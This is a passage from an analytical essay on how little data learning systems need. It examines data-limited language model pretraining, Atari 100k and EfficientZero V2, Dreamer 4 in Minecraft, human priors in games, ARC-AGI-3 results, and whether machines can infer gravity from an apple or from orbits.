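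The rest of the 5.17 comes from two rounds of curve fitting. The researchers estimated the limit as more members are added to the ensemble at each of four model sizes, then fitted a curve through those four limits. For single models, repeating the experiment with three random seeds moved the estimated limit by at most 0.02. The ensemble estimate is more open to error because it extrapolates twice.

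Whether the saving would survive at the scale of a frontier model is much less certain. The group repeated its experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted each recipe with a law of the form A/D^α + E, where D is the number of tokens. If two recipes have the same α and E, the better one saves the same proportion of data at every scale, namely

(A₁/A₂)^(1/α).

The fitted exponents were close, between 0.23 and 0.24, and the estimates of E ranged from 1.89 to 1.96. But when the standard recipe's curve is extended to the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen3, more data could reduce the loss by only about 0.11, and the estimates of E differ by up to 0.07. At that scale, the fits are too imprecise to distinguish a fivefold saving in data from one several times larger or smaller.

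A second experiment produced a larger data saving, which the paper reports as 17.5-fold. The group continued training Llama 3.2 3B, which had already been pretrained, on mathematical web pages. An ensemble of eight models that used about 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model that used the full 73 billion averaged 39.2%.

However, the 73-billion-token run used another group's settings, while Kim and colleagues had tuned theirs. Smaller batches and repeated epochs alone raised the score on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%, before any averaging. Similar tuning might well have improved the larger run, so some of the 17.5-fold gain probably comes from tuning. In any case, the result belongs with the trained-mind reading, since these models had already learned a great deal before training on any of this text.

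### How much a text can yield

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, tried to put a general figure on the value of going over old material. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and extended the Chinchilla formula by replacing the number of tokens D with

D + ηD′.

D′ is the number of derived tokens, meaning repeats or paraphrases of the original text, and η is how much each is worth compared with a fresh token. It starts near 1 and falls as derived tokens accumulate, so the total approaches a ceiling of D(1 + R*).

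For a model of 600 million parameters with 20 tokens of fresh text per parameter, their fitted constants put R* at about 4, which makes endless rereading worth five times the original text. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the benefit of rereading levels off sooner and at a lower level for larger models. Rereading helps more when the text is small. For 200 million tokens, the same constants put R* at about 22, almost regardless of model size, so rereading could make the text worth 23 times as much as a single pass. These estimates are rough because the confidence intervals on the exponents are wide. The formula also cannot represent loss that rises with more epochs, which Kim and colleagues saw when they left weight decay at its usual setting.

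The 23-fold figure is consistent with the smaller Stanford one because Qin and colleagues compare repetition with a single pass through the text, whereas the standard recipe in the Stanford experiments already included repetition.

Only small models reached better peak performance by training on paraphrases than by repeating the original documents. Paraphrasing also brings in outside knowledge, because the language model that rewrote the documents had itself been trained extensively.

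Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, mostly avoids this problem, although it uses a separate outside model to find pairs of documents on related subjects in the training text. The method trains a model to write one document of each pair given the other, then uses that model to produce new documents for the main training. Writing a plausible companion document requires inferring what the original was about, which draws on connections that ordinary training ignores because it treats documents as unrelated. In tests with 3 billion and 6 billion parameters, the method achieved up to about 60% of the improvement that twenty times as much distinct text would have brought. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the amount of text, that is equivalent to having up to about six times the data (20^0.6). The baseline was training repeatedly on the same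 text, so the gain is about the same size as the one from ensembles.

Lee and colleagues (2026) went further and began training without text, on sequences generated by cellular automata, the kind of rule-governed grid that the parable's observers considered as an explanation of the stars. Each sequence followed a different random rule, so a model could predict it only by working out the rule from what came before. After about 160 million tokens of these sequences, training on ordinary text went 1.4 to 1.6 times faster and ended with up to 6% lower perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. Starting with the automata helped more than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of web text. A useful prior can evidently come from computation, without any observations of the world. But this one lowered perplexity by only a few per cent, and the model still had to be trained on the text.

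The BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, tests what language models can learn from 10 million or 100 million words, a range that covers most children's experience. Its organisers reported that, on the contest's own tests, the winners of the first round outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Many of those tests concern grammar, which takes far less text to learn than facts about the world do, so the result does not show that the gap in sample efficiency between models and children has closed. Several teams presented easier material first, as one would for a child, and mostly gained little from it. In the 2024 round, the winning model learned both to continue a text and to fill in missing words. The organisers also found that entries which used more computation tended to score higher, so computation accounted for much of the difference between good and bad entries even with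 child-sized data.

### Gwern's proposal

The essayist Gwern Branwen thinks that experiments like these have stopped far too early. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training a network of more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion, on about 100 million carefully chosen words. Branwen argues that current models learn whatever combination of memorised fragments and shortcuts first gives a low loss, which then prevents them from reaching a more general solution, and that the brain can get past this stage because it is so large relative to the amount it learns.

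The main evidence comes from "grokking". In the original experiment, a small network memorized a table of simple arithmetic and failed on every problem outside it. When training continued long after the network had perfect scores on the examples, it sometimes began to solve the unseen problems too, because it had found a general method. Weight decay made this more likely. Gwern proposes trying to produce the same change in a language model by repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps in which training adjusts parameters. Large steps would move the model away from its current solution, and small ones would let it settle into a new one.

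Nobody has tried this at anything like the proposed size. Kim and colleagues support half of the idea, since large models with strong regularisation did learn more from a fixed text. But their curve flattens at a few billion parameters, and their largest models trained best with smaller learning rates than their smallest ones. Gwern can reply that the method should appear to fail until the change comes, and that a smooth curve fitted to earlier results would not predict it. That is true of grokking in small networks, but it makes the conjecture hard to disprove without a lot of compute. Gwern suggests starting with small models on unusually hard arithmetic problems, and checking whether the new training schedule improves their results faster as the models grow. Until someone gets a positive result there, it would be a mistake to assume that language models can become much more sample-efficient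 this way.

### Progress in computation and progress in data

AI training has become much more efficient, but most published measurements are of computation. A method that halves the computation needed for a given ability may still require just as much text.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of publicly documented training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better collections reduced the computation needed to reach a given score 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The "data" in the title refers to better-chosen text, which is easily confused with needing less text. Choosing the best pages from the whole internet requires having the whole internet, so a superintelligence that had only three webcam frames could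 not improve its data this way.

The 3.7-fold gain from recipes is more relevant here. In compute-optimal training, the number of tokens grows roughly as the square root of computation, so using 3.7 times less computation would mean using about 1.9 times less text. At 1.9-fold every six years, closing a 50,000-fold gap would take about a century, but this is a poor forecast because researchers in those years were mostly trying to save computation or make larger training runs possible. When Kim and colleagues tried to save data, they got a larger gain in a single project.

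A sudden improvement in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 has encouraged more optimistic readings. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and proposed the measure as a basis for safety limits that companies could share. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This means the average probability a model gave to the correct next token rose by around 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

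The chart plots this striking change in loss against date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wants it plotted against the computation used for training, but testing the sparse-data premise would require plotting it against the number of training tokens. Loss falls when a company trains a bigger model, gives it more text or includes more code in the mixture, and none of these makes the model a more efficient learner. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from the accumulated research and computation all at once, which would partly explain the steep part of the line.

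The sample of code used for this measurement was small, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The same post points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. Most of that progress came from later stages of training, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. Kaplan (2026) stresses the same limitation when publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. These figures therefore can't show whether OpenAI's models became better at learning from each token in 2026.

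### The part of the gap that remains

A fivefold reduction in the data needed is small compared with the gap of at least 50,000-fold between people and frontier models. A more generous estimate would multiply the 7-fold gain from making a compute-optimal model infinitely large, the 23-fold gain from rereading a small text, and the 5.17-fold gain from regularisation and ensembles. Together these come to a little over 800-fold, which would leave a gap of about 60-fold. But this estimate counts some gains twice, since the 5.17-fold figure already assumes models of unlimited size, and Qin and colleagues also tuned weight decay, a form of regularisation. Synthetic documents might help further, but they draw on the same text as rereading and ensembles do, and nobody has measured how much of their benefit would be new.

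This counts against the blank-start reading, which relies on abundant computation to make up for scarce data. With today's methods, computation does so only up to a point. Using ten thousand times as much computation on one person's lifetime of language helped about as much as having a few lifetimes of language to train on.

The asymptote of 3.17 is the limit of one training recipe, and a better recipe could learn more from the same 200 million tokens. The researchers had already lowered the limit from 3.43 to 3.17 by finding a better way to use the text. Solomonoff's theorem gives an idea of how much further it might fall. The loss of 3.17 is about 1.25 above the level that Kim and colleagues' fits predict for unlimited text. The theorem guarantees an ideal reasoner a smaller average excess over 200 million tokens if the shortest program that produces the text's true probabilities is under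 about 45 megabytes. Nobody knows whether it is that short. A grammar of English would fit easily, but the program also has to cover whatever people write about on the web.

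## Learning video games in two hours

Video games allow a cleaner comparison of how quickly people and programs learn than language does. A person and a program can start the same unfamiliar game, and a researcher can count the minutes or key presses each needs, whereas the time a person takes to learn a first language can't be separated from the rest of childhood. Programs have also used computation to make up for scarce data to a much greater extent in games than in text, where Kim and colleagues found a fivefold saving.

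Modern work on the problem began with DQN (Deep Q-Network), which DeepMind published in 2015. It learned to play 49 games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, using only the screen and the score. It reached at least three quarters of a professional tester's score on more than half of them. DQN's network estimates how many points will follow from each possible action. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, sometimes tries a random one, and then adjusts the estimate towards what happened. DQN needed about 38 days of play to learn each game.

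Researchers now use a stricter test called Atari 100k. A program gets 100,000 moves in each of 26 games and holds each move for four frames, so it sees 400,000 frames, or 1.85 hours of play. That is a five-hundredth of what DQN had. The usual measure is

(program's score − random score) / (human score − random score),

which gives 0 for random play and 1 for the human level. The human scores come from the professional tester in the DQN work, and *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes them as those of a person with two hours of play.

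### Practising inside a learned model

EfficientZero V2, built mainly at Tsinghua University (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), has the best result on this test. Like DQN, it starts with random parameters, but it learns to predict the game and then does most of its practice on its own predictions.

One network compresses the screen into a set of numbers. Another uses those numbers and a possible action to predict the next set of numbers and any points scored. Training compares the predicted numbers with those computed from the real next screen, over five moves in a row. The model therefore learns from every move, including the many that score nothing. Two more networks propose good actions and estimate how many more points will be scored.

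Before each real move, the system chooses up to eight candidate actions and tests them in the learned model, using 16 simulated steps in total. It divides the first steps among the candidates, drops the weaker half, and uses the remaining steps on the better ones. Training then makes the action-suggesting network more likely to suggest the actions that ranked highest in the search, so the next search starts from better suggestions.

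EfficientZero V2 also re-analyses old play. A position from early in training may have led to a quick death only because the program was still bad at the game, so the recorded outcome makes the position look worse than it is. The system searches again from such positions with its current model and replaces the old estimate of a position's value with the average value of the simulated continuations. For recent moves, and early in training when the model is still inaccurate, it relies on the points it actually scored.

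After two hours of play, EfficientZero V2's mean score across 26 games was 2.43 times the human level, and its median was 1.29 times. It beat the human tester in 15 of the games. Its scores in Breakout and Demon Attack, each more than 12 times the human level, raise the mean considerably.

It failed badly in other games. It scored 100 points in the detective game Private Eye, where the tester scored 69,571, and 1,974 in Seaquest against 42,055. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, it scored nothing. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) explains that points in Freeway come only from a complete crossing, which random play almost never achieves. A model trained only on play that earned no points will predict none for every action, which gives planning no basis for choosing between actions. Several systems with lower average scores do learn to cross, so the failure is not inevitable.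 But the 26 games already exclude those that demand advanced exploration or memory.

No later system appears to have overtaken it. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still lists it as the record holder, and *Simulus* (2025) reached a mean of 1.645. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox tried the method that had worked with text, combining five copies of BBF, a large network that learns without a model of the game. This raised the average over the middle half of results from 0.84 to 0.96 and took about eight times the computation. A single network of roughly the same total size scored only 0.72.

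### Whether imagined play counts as data

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, objects that results like these don't count most of the practice. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, which played 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have played the rest "in its head", Byrnes would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how AlphaZero learns. He adds that a person who replays a chess game mentally is mostly ignoring their surroundings, so the replay takes the place of new experience. A computer can replay games and take in new experience at the same time.

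EfficientZero V2 also practices on imagined moves, which the two-hour figure doesn't count. The system makes about one training update per real move, and each update draws 256 stored positions and imagines 16 steps from each. That comes to some 410 million imagined moves per game, or about 4,000 for every real one, and playing them at the console's normal speed would take more than ten months. Many are short variations on the same few positions, so the system learns much less from them than it would from ten months of real play, but a person who spends two hours with Breakout does nothing comparable.

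Byrnes's objection is persuasive as an argument about whether machines learn as efficiently as brains. It has less force against the sparse-data premise, which limits observations but not computation. The observers in Yudkowsky's parable have plentiful computation and scarce data, and Byrnes accepts that such methods are useful under those conditions.

### Minecraft from recordings

Minecraft is much larger than any Atari game. Each world is new and practically endless, and finding a diamond requires making tools from wood, then stone, then iron. DreamerV3, the system in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first to find diamonds without human examples or a planned series of lessons. It needed up to 100 million steps, or about 58 days at the game's 20 steps a second.

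Its successor, Dreamer 4, never played the actual game during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*) trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded play by hired players, including their key presses and mouse movements. It first learned to predict the video from earlier frames and the player's actions. Next it learned to imitate what players did in 20 tasks and to predict when a task was complete. Then it practised by reinforcement learning inside its own simulation, with predicted success as the reward.

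The researchers tested it in 1,000 new worlds for an hour each, prompting it through the intermediate tasks. It made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron one 29% of the time. It found a diamond in 0.7% of the worlds, or about seven. Experienced players take around 20 minutes on average to find one. Still, an earlier OpenAI agent that had learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube video seldom got much further than making sticks.

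Dreamer 4 learned mostly by watching. When Hafner and colleagues provided the key presses and mouse movements for only 100 hours of video, the model kept 85% or 100% of the benefit of having them for all of it, depending on the measure of image accuracy. It could also predict the effects of actions in two regions of the game, with their own scenery and materials, that it had seen only in videos without key presses. Yudkowsky's machine with a webcam also learns by watching, but it gets three frames, whereas Dreamer 4 watched about 183 million, recorded by people who already knew how to play.

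### What players know before they start

The Atari tester had two hours with each game but brought decades of other experience. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues tried to measure how much that experience helps. They built a browser game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, fetches a key and reaches a door. They recruited 120 people online for each version of the game and told them to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible, but did not explain the goal.

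| Change to the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual key sequence | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Background hides which surfaces are usable | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for monsters | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Usable surfaces also all look different | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
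| Decoy blocks hide the plain objects | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All the visual cues masked together | 20 | 40 | about 9 times the original |

Turning the screen on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the time to about three minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys.

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were both plain blocks, only 42 of 120 people did. With every visual cue masked, players wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay. The 20-minute average presumably leaves out the people who quit, so it may understate the difficulty.

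The group also tested a learning program that has a form of artificial curiosity: it rewards itself for reaching situations it predicts badly. They used a smaller game because the full one was too hard for it. Hiding the objects' meaning, adding decoys or disguising the usable surfaces didn't significantly affect its performance, but it took nearly twice as many moves when similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues think this is because its network applies the same pattern detectors across the whole screen, which builds in the assumption that things that look alike are alike.

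Familiar pictures help people a great deal, but they explain only part of the human advantage. In the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal pictures and 6,500 with disguised ones, while the program needed about 4 million with either. Disguising the pictures therefore cut the human advantage from roughly 1,300-fold to 600-fold.

The remaining advantage could come from other priors. Even in the hardest version that the participants played, they knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves the figure left and that a game has a goal. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could barely finish the game themselves, even though they had played hundreds of rounds of an earlier version. In 2021, Tsividis and colleagues described a program that started with general notions of objects, physics, agents and goals, and learned a set of Atari-style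 games almost as quickly as people do. This suggests that priors can explain most of the human advantage in learning games, though nobody has tested a person without any priors.

Strong priors can also mislead. In another of Dubey's games, 30 people saw a princess and walked straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward because it found prizes hidden in the empty space.

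### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, compares people and AI systems that both start with plenty of knowledge. Each game has a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and a set of legal actions. Players get no rules or stated goal, but people can solve all of the games. The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number taken by people playing for the first time (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). A score of 100% means that the system matches or beats the human baseline on every level.

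The best AI systems went from almost nothing to the human level in about six months.

| System (2026) | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, March | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December | 81.2% | – |

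The December results come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard set-up a model keeps only the notes it writes, while the other set-up also preserves its earlier reasoning. A similar change had already tripled GPT-5.6's score, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Much of the earlier failure was therefore a problem of memory. Since people remember what they were thinking a moment ago, the higher figures are arguably the fairer comparison with humans.

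ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning preserved, used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. It reduced each game to a compact set of logical rules and used them to plan. Zeng and colleagues had earlier built a system that makes models do this explicitly. It writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program against everything it has seen, and plans inside it. With Claude models, it scored 99% on the public games. The method is much like EfficientZero V2's, except that a few lines of code replace the learned network.

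In the standard set-up, raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. The model reasoned more before each action but finished the games in fewer actions, which cut the cost from $48,090 to $26,098.

These results support the trained-mind reading, at least for small puzzles, because every system in the table had learned from an enormous amount of text before it played a game. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest system that had also learned from an enormous amount of text. It keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses, and it scored 75.56 without training any parameters on the test games.

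### From closed worlds to open ones

EfficientZero V2 is better evidence on the blank-start reading, because it started with random parameters. It shows that a machine can learn a small world quickly if it does enough computation on each observation. But Atari games are very small worlds. Many fit on a 4-kilobyte cartridge, so for a learner that already knows the console, Solomonoff's K for such a game is at most about 33,000 bits, which is less than the raw data in a single screen image. An ideal reasoner might need only a tiny fraction of the 400,000 frames that the best existing system gets.

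Atari games also restart on demand, show most of what matters on one screen and give points for success. The physical world has none of these features, and Minecraft lacks some of them. In Minecraft, Dreamer 4 needed months of recorded human play and still found a diamond less than 1% of the time.

We can only guess whether the same methods would work in an open world. Byrnes doubts that any known general algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours after the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, videos and books. The LessWrong author he was answering put the chance at about 60% that a much larger EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from roughly two years of varied driving, but nobody has run that experiment.

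## Finding the law of gravity from apples and orbits

Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. That claim is specific enough to check with arithmetic. Researchers have since tried a much larger version of the problem on real learning systems, using planets and billions of tokens.

### What three frames contain

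Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames a second, and let y₁, y₂ and y₃ be the distance the apple has fallen in three successive frames. It moves y₂ − y₁ in the first interval and y₃ − y₂ in the second. Subtracting one from the other gives the "second difference", which measures how much the apple has sped up:

y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁ = g × (1/30)² ≈ 1.1 cm

Here g is the acceleration of falling objects, 9.8 metres per second squared. If the picture is 480 pixels tall and covers two metres, 1.1 cm is about 2.6 pixels. A program that locates the apple to a tenth of a pixel would measure g to within about 10%.

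The three frames give the learner one number, an acceleration of 2.6 pixels per frame per frame. A curve of constant acceleration can pass through any three heights, so testing whether the acceleration is constant takes a fourth frame. The learner also doesn't know how many metres a pixel covers or how much time passes between frames, so it can't convert the number to metres per second squared.

We also can't tell from the fall whether apples obey Newton's law of gravity or a rule that everything speeds up downwards at the same rate. Under Newton's law, gravity weakens with distance from the centre of the Earth, but over a one-metre drop it changes by only three parts in ten million. That would alter the second difference by about 3 nanometres. Relativity's corrections are far smaller. For a fall of height h they are of order gh/c², where c is the speed of light, or about 10⁻¹⁶ for one metre.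 They shift the apple's position by less than a tenth of the width of a proton, which is nearly forty trillion times smaller than a pixel.

### The dispute over the apple

In 2023 titotal, a blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, wrote a long rebuttal of Yudkowsky's sentence about the webcam. In titotal's reading, three frames would put Newtonian gravity near the top of a superintelligence's list of hypotheses, and one frame of an apple and one of grass would give general relativity a decent probability. This is a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made, though many readers had understood him that way.

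titotal concedes that the first few images could teach a great deal. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, marks near its middle shift more than marks near its edge, and some disappear on one side while new ones appear on the other. A clever observer could infer a solid object in three-dimensional space. But the returns diminish quickly, because the 2,001st frame of a steady fall contains almost nothing that the first 2,000 did not.

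A video of two falling apples might even count against Newton's law that every mass attracts every other, because the apples fall side by side without visibly approaching each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each of them little more than a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure for the movement is about ten times smaller, apparently because the calculation doesn't divide by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls in a laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a draught-proof enclosure.

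Many other explanations fit the film as well as Newton's does. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, a learner has to assume that an object about 10²⁵ times heavier than the apple lies just out of view, with its centre millions of times farther away than anything in the picture.

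Commenters replied that general relativity only has to be among the hypotheses the learner considers. An apple's fall is as compatible with Einstein's theory as with Newton's, so how the learner ranks them depends on which it already considers simpler. A mind that had thoroughly explored the mathematics of curved spaces might find Einstein's equations about as simple as Newton's. titotal answered that relativity is a natural step for someone who knows what Einstein knew, including the laws of electromagnetism and the evidence that light has a constant speed, but that three frames of a falling apple provide none of this.

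The commenters' reply successfully defends Yudkowsky's sentence, but it implies that the webcam frames contribute almost nothing. A mind that writes down every short set of equations will write down general relativity before it has seen any frames. Suppose relativity takes 100 more bits to specify than a rule of constant downward acceleration. A learner that halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, as in Solomonoff induction, starts with odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 against relativity, relative to the simpler rule. Both hypotheses predict the same pixels for the fall, so the odds are unchanged after three frames.

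A better defence of the claim is that the picture records how light behaves as well as how the apple falls, for example in the coloured fringes produced by a lens and the way water drops bend the scene behind them. Physicists went from studying light to electromagnetism, and from there to relativity. Some commenters added that apples are made of atoms and grow on living things, which most imaginable laws of physics would not allow. titotal replied that a webcam only measures the total light passing through three colour filters, which is too little to reconstruct a spectrum. He then revealed that both pictures in his essay were computer graphics, made by software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A picture of an apple can therefore exist without a real apple made of atoms.

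One commenter objected that even a fake picture is evidence about its makers' world, because the artists must have modelled their apple on something. That is true, but only a learner that already knows about artists could make much use of that evidence. The apple's motion contributes very little information, but nobody has estimated how much an ordinary webcam frame contains about optics or chemistry, so the claim remains undecided on the limit reading.

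### The alien-message contest

In 2022 a related argument on LessWrong led to an experiment. Some readers doubted that anyone could decode an unfamiliar signal without help, as the civilisation in Yudkowsky's parable does. *Contest: An Alien Message* therefore gave readers a binary file, supposedly from the organiser's friend at NASA, and challenged them to find a short program that would generate it. They could work together and had about two weeks.

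Participants needed two days. They noticed a pattern that repeated every eight bytes, the size of a standard computer format for numbers with a fractional part. Read in that format, the file was a list of 2,095 numbers beginning 1.3, 2.1, −0.5, 0.65, 1.05. Some numbers were half of an earlier one, and others came in pairs such as −1.15 and 1.15.

One participant worked out the rule from these clues. The program starts with a list of three numbers and repeatedly extends it. At each step it looks at the next two unused numbers, a and b. If either has an absolute value greater than 2, the program appends a/2 and moves forward one place. Otherwise it appends ab + 1, a − b and b − a, and moves forward two places. The participant's version reproduced the file exactly.

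The inference was impressive because the file was only about a thirtieth of the size of the first grid in the parable. But the solvers recognised the number format because nearly every computer uses it. One of the sceptics whose arguments had prompted the contest complained that he had explicitly excluded such trivial encodings. The organiser agreed that the puzzle had been a little too easy, and noted that the file contained everything the program had produced, whereas scientific measurements usually capture a small part of a much larger system. The file was also about forty times as long as the winning program, so the solvers had plenty of data by the standards of Solomonoff's theory. A harder follow-up, *Challenge*, used a program that takes nearly ten minutes to run on a laptop, so every wrong guess is slow to test.

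### A network that predicts orbits

Orbits are better evidence about gravity than falling apples, because planets at different distances from a star show how its pull changes with distance. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later found the force law that explains the ellipses and much else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network that had learned to predict orbits would also find Newton's law.

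They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and converted the positions into 20 billion tokens. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network used in language models, on these tokens. When it predicted a planet's position one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that the planet would stay where it was. At 100 steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

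To find out what the network had learned, the group developed an inductive bias probe, a test of how a model generalises from a few examples. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future depends only on its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. A model that had learned this should also use that state to generalise when it learns something new about orbits.

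Vafa and colleagues created 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In every dataset the quantity to predict was a different, randomly chosen linear function of the state. They trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset, then had all the copies make predictions for the same new orbits. For two orbits x and x′, similarity is

I(x, x′) = −average of [m(x) − m(x′)]²,

where m(x) is one copy's prediction for x and the average runs over all 100 copies. The closer this is to zero, the more consistently the copies treat the two orbits alike. The researchers compared the result with that of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input. The network did not match it. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

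They also tested gravity directly by training the network further on the forces acting on the planets of our solar system. Given 1% of the true values, the network predicted the rest poorly. An oracle that looked up the two most similar known states did well with the same 1%.

For a larger test, they trained the network on force magnitudes from about 10,000 simulated systems. They then applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five random samples of the network's predictions. Their program, PySR, tries many formulas and favours those that are both accurate and simple. In the formulas below, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between the bodies.

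| Sample | Best formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas do not include distance at all. From the oracle's predictions, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

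The table is good evidence that the network's predictions did not follow Newton's law, but much weaker evidence about what they did follow. When predictions follow no simple rule, a formula search still has to return a formula, and a different sample of points can easily produce a different one. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the network had stored five strange laws of gravity.

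In the solar-system test, the researchers rescaled the forces so that the masses didn't matter. Otherwise the test might have been unfair, because a light planet and a heavy one follow practically the same orbit around a star, so the network could not work out a planet's mass from its path. They trained another network on pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose movements do depend on how the mass is divided between them. The formula search on this network's predictions gave m₁/e^r, which is also wrong.

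Experiments with the board game Othello suggest why good prediction was not enough. Networks trained to predict moves chose legal ones more than 99% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues trained them further to reconstruct the board, the networks often put pieces in the wrong places, but the incorrect board often allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Their original training had rewarded them only for predicting moves, which did not require knowing the whole board. Similarly, a network that can predict an orbit by continuing an ellipse does not need to work out the forces.

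### Language models that already know the law

The same paper includes a small test of three language models that had certainly read about Newton's law: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting the sun, with the force given for ten of them, and had to predict the force for the rest. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. The researchers repeated this for five solar systems. Most of the predictions were poor, and the formula search did not recover Newton's law from them. The formulas it found were still simpler than those for the network trained on orbits.

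A solver who guessed that the numbers were gravitational forces could have finished the task with a calculator. Multiplying one known force by the square of its distance gives a constant, and dividing that constant by the square of any other distance gives the missing force. The ten values alone may not have been much of a hint, though. In the paper's printed example, the planet moves from 27.0 to 25.6 times the Earth's distance from the sun between the first position and the last, which changes the force by only about 11%, and many different formulas would fit such a small change.

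This result is evidence against the trained-mind reading for those models, since they had the right prior knowledge and did not apply it. But they date from the first half of 2025. The models that reached human level on ARC-AGI-3 in late 2026 did so by working out hidden rules from a few observations, and they might well do better on this task.

### Searching for formulas

Other programs have recovered Newton's law from far less data. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, used 30 years of real positions for 31 bodies, including the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. Searching for a formula directly in so much data would have taken too long. They first trained a small neural network to calculate the force between any two bodies, then used PySR to find a formula that matched the network's output at 500 points. Out of more than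 100 million candidates, the highest-scoring was

**F** = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³,

where **r** is the arrow from one body to the other. This is Newton's law, since dividing an arrow of length r by r³ leaves a strength proportional to 1/r². The formula predicted the planets' paths better than the network from which PySR had extracted it. With the formula in place, the researchers could also estimate the bodies' masses to within 1.6% on average.

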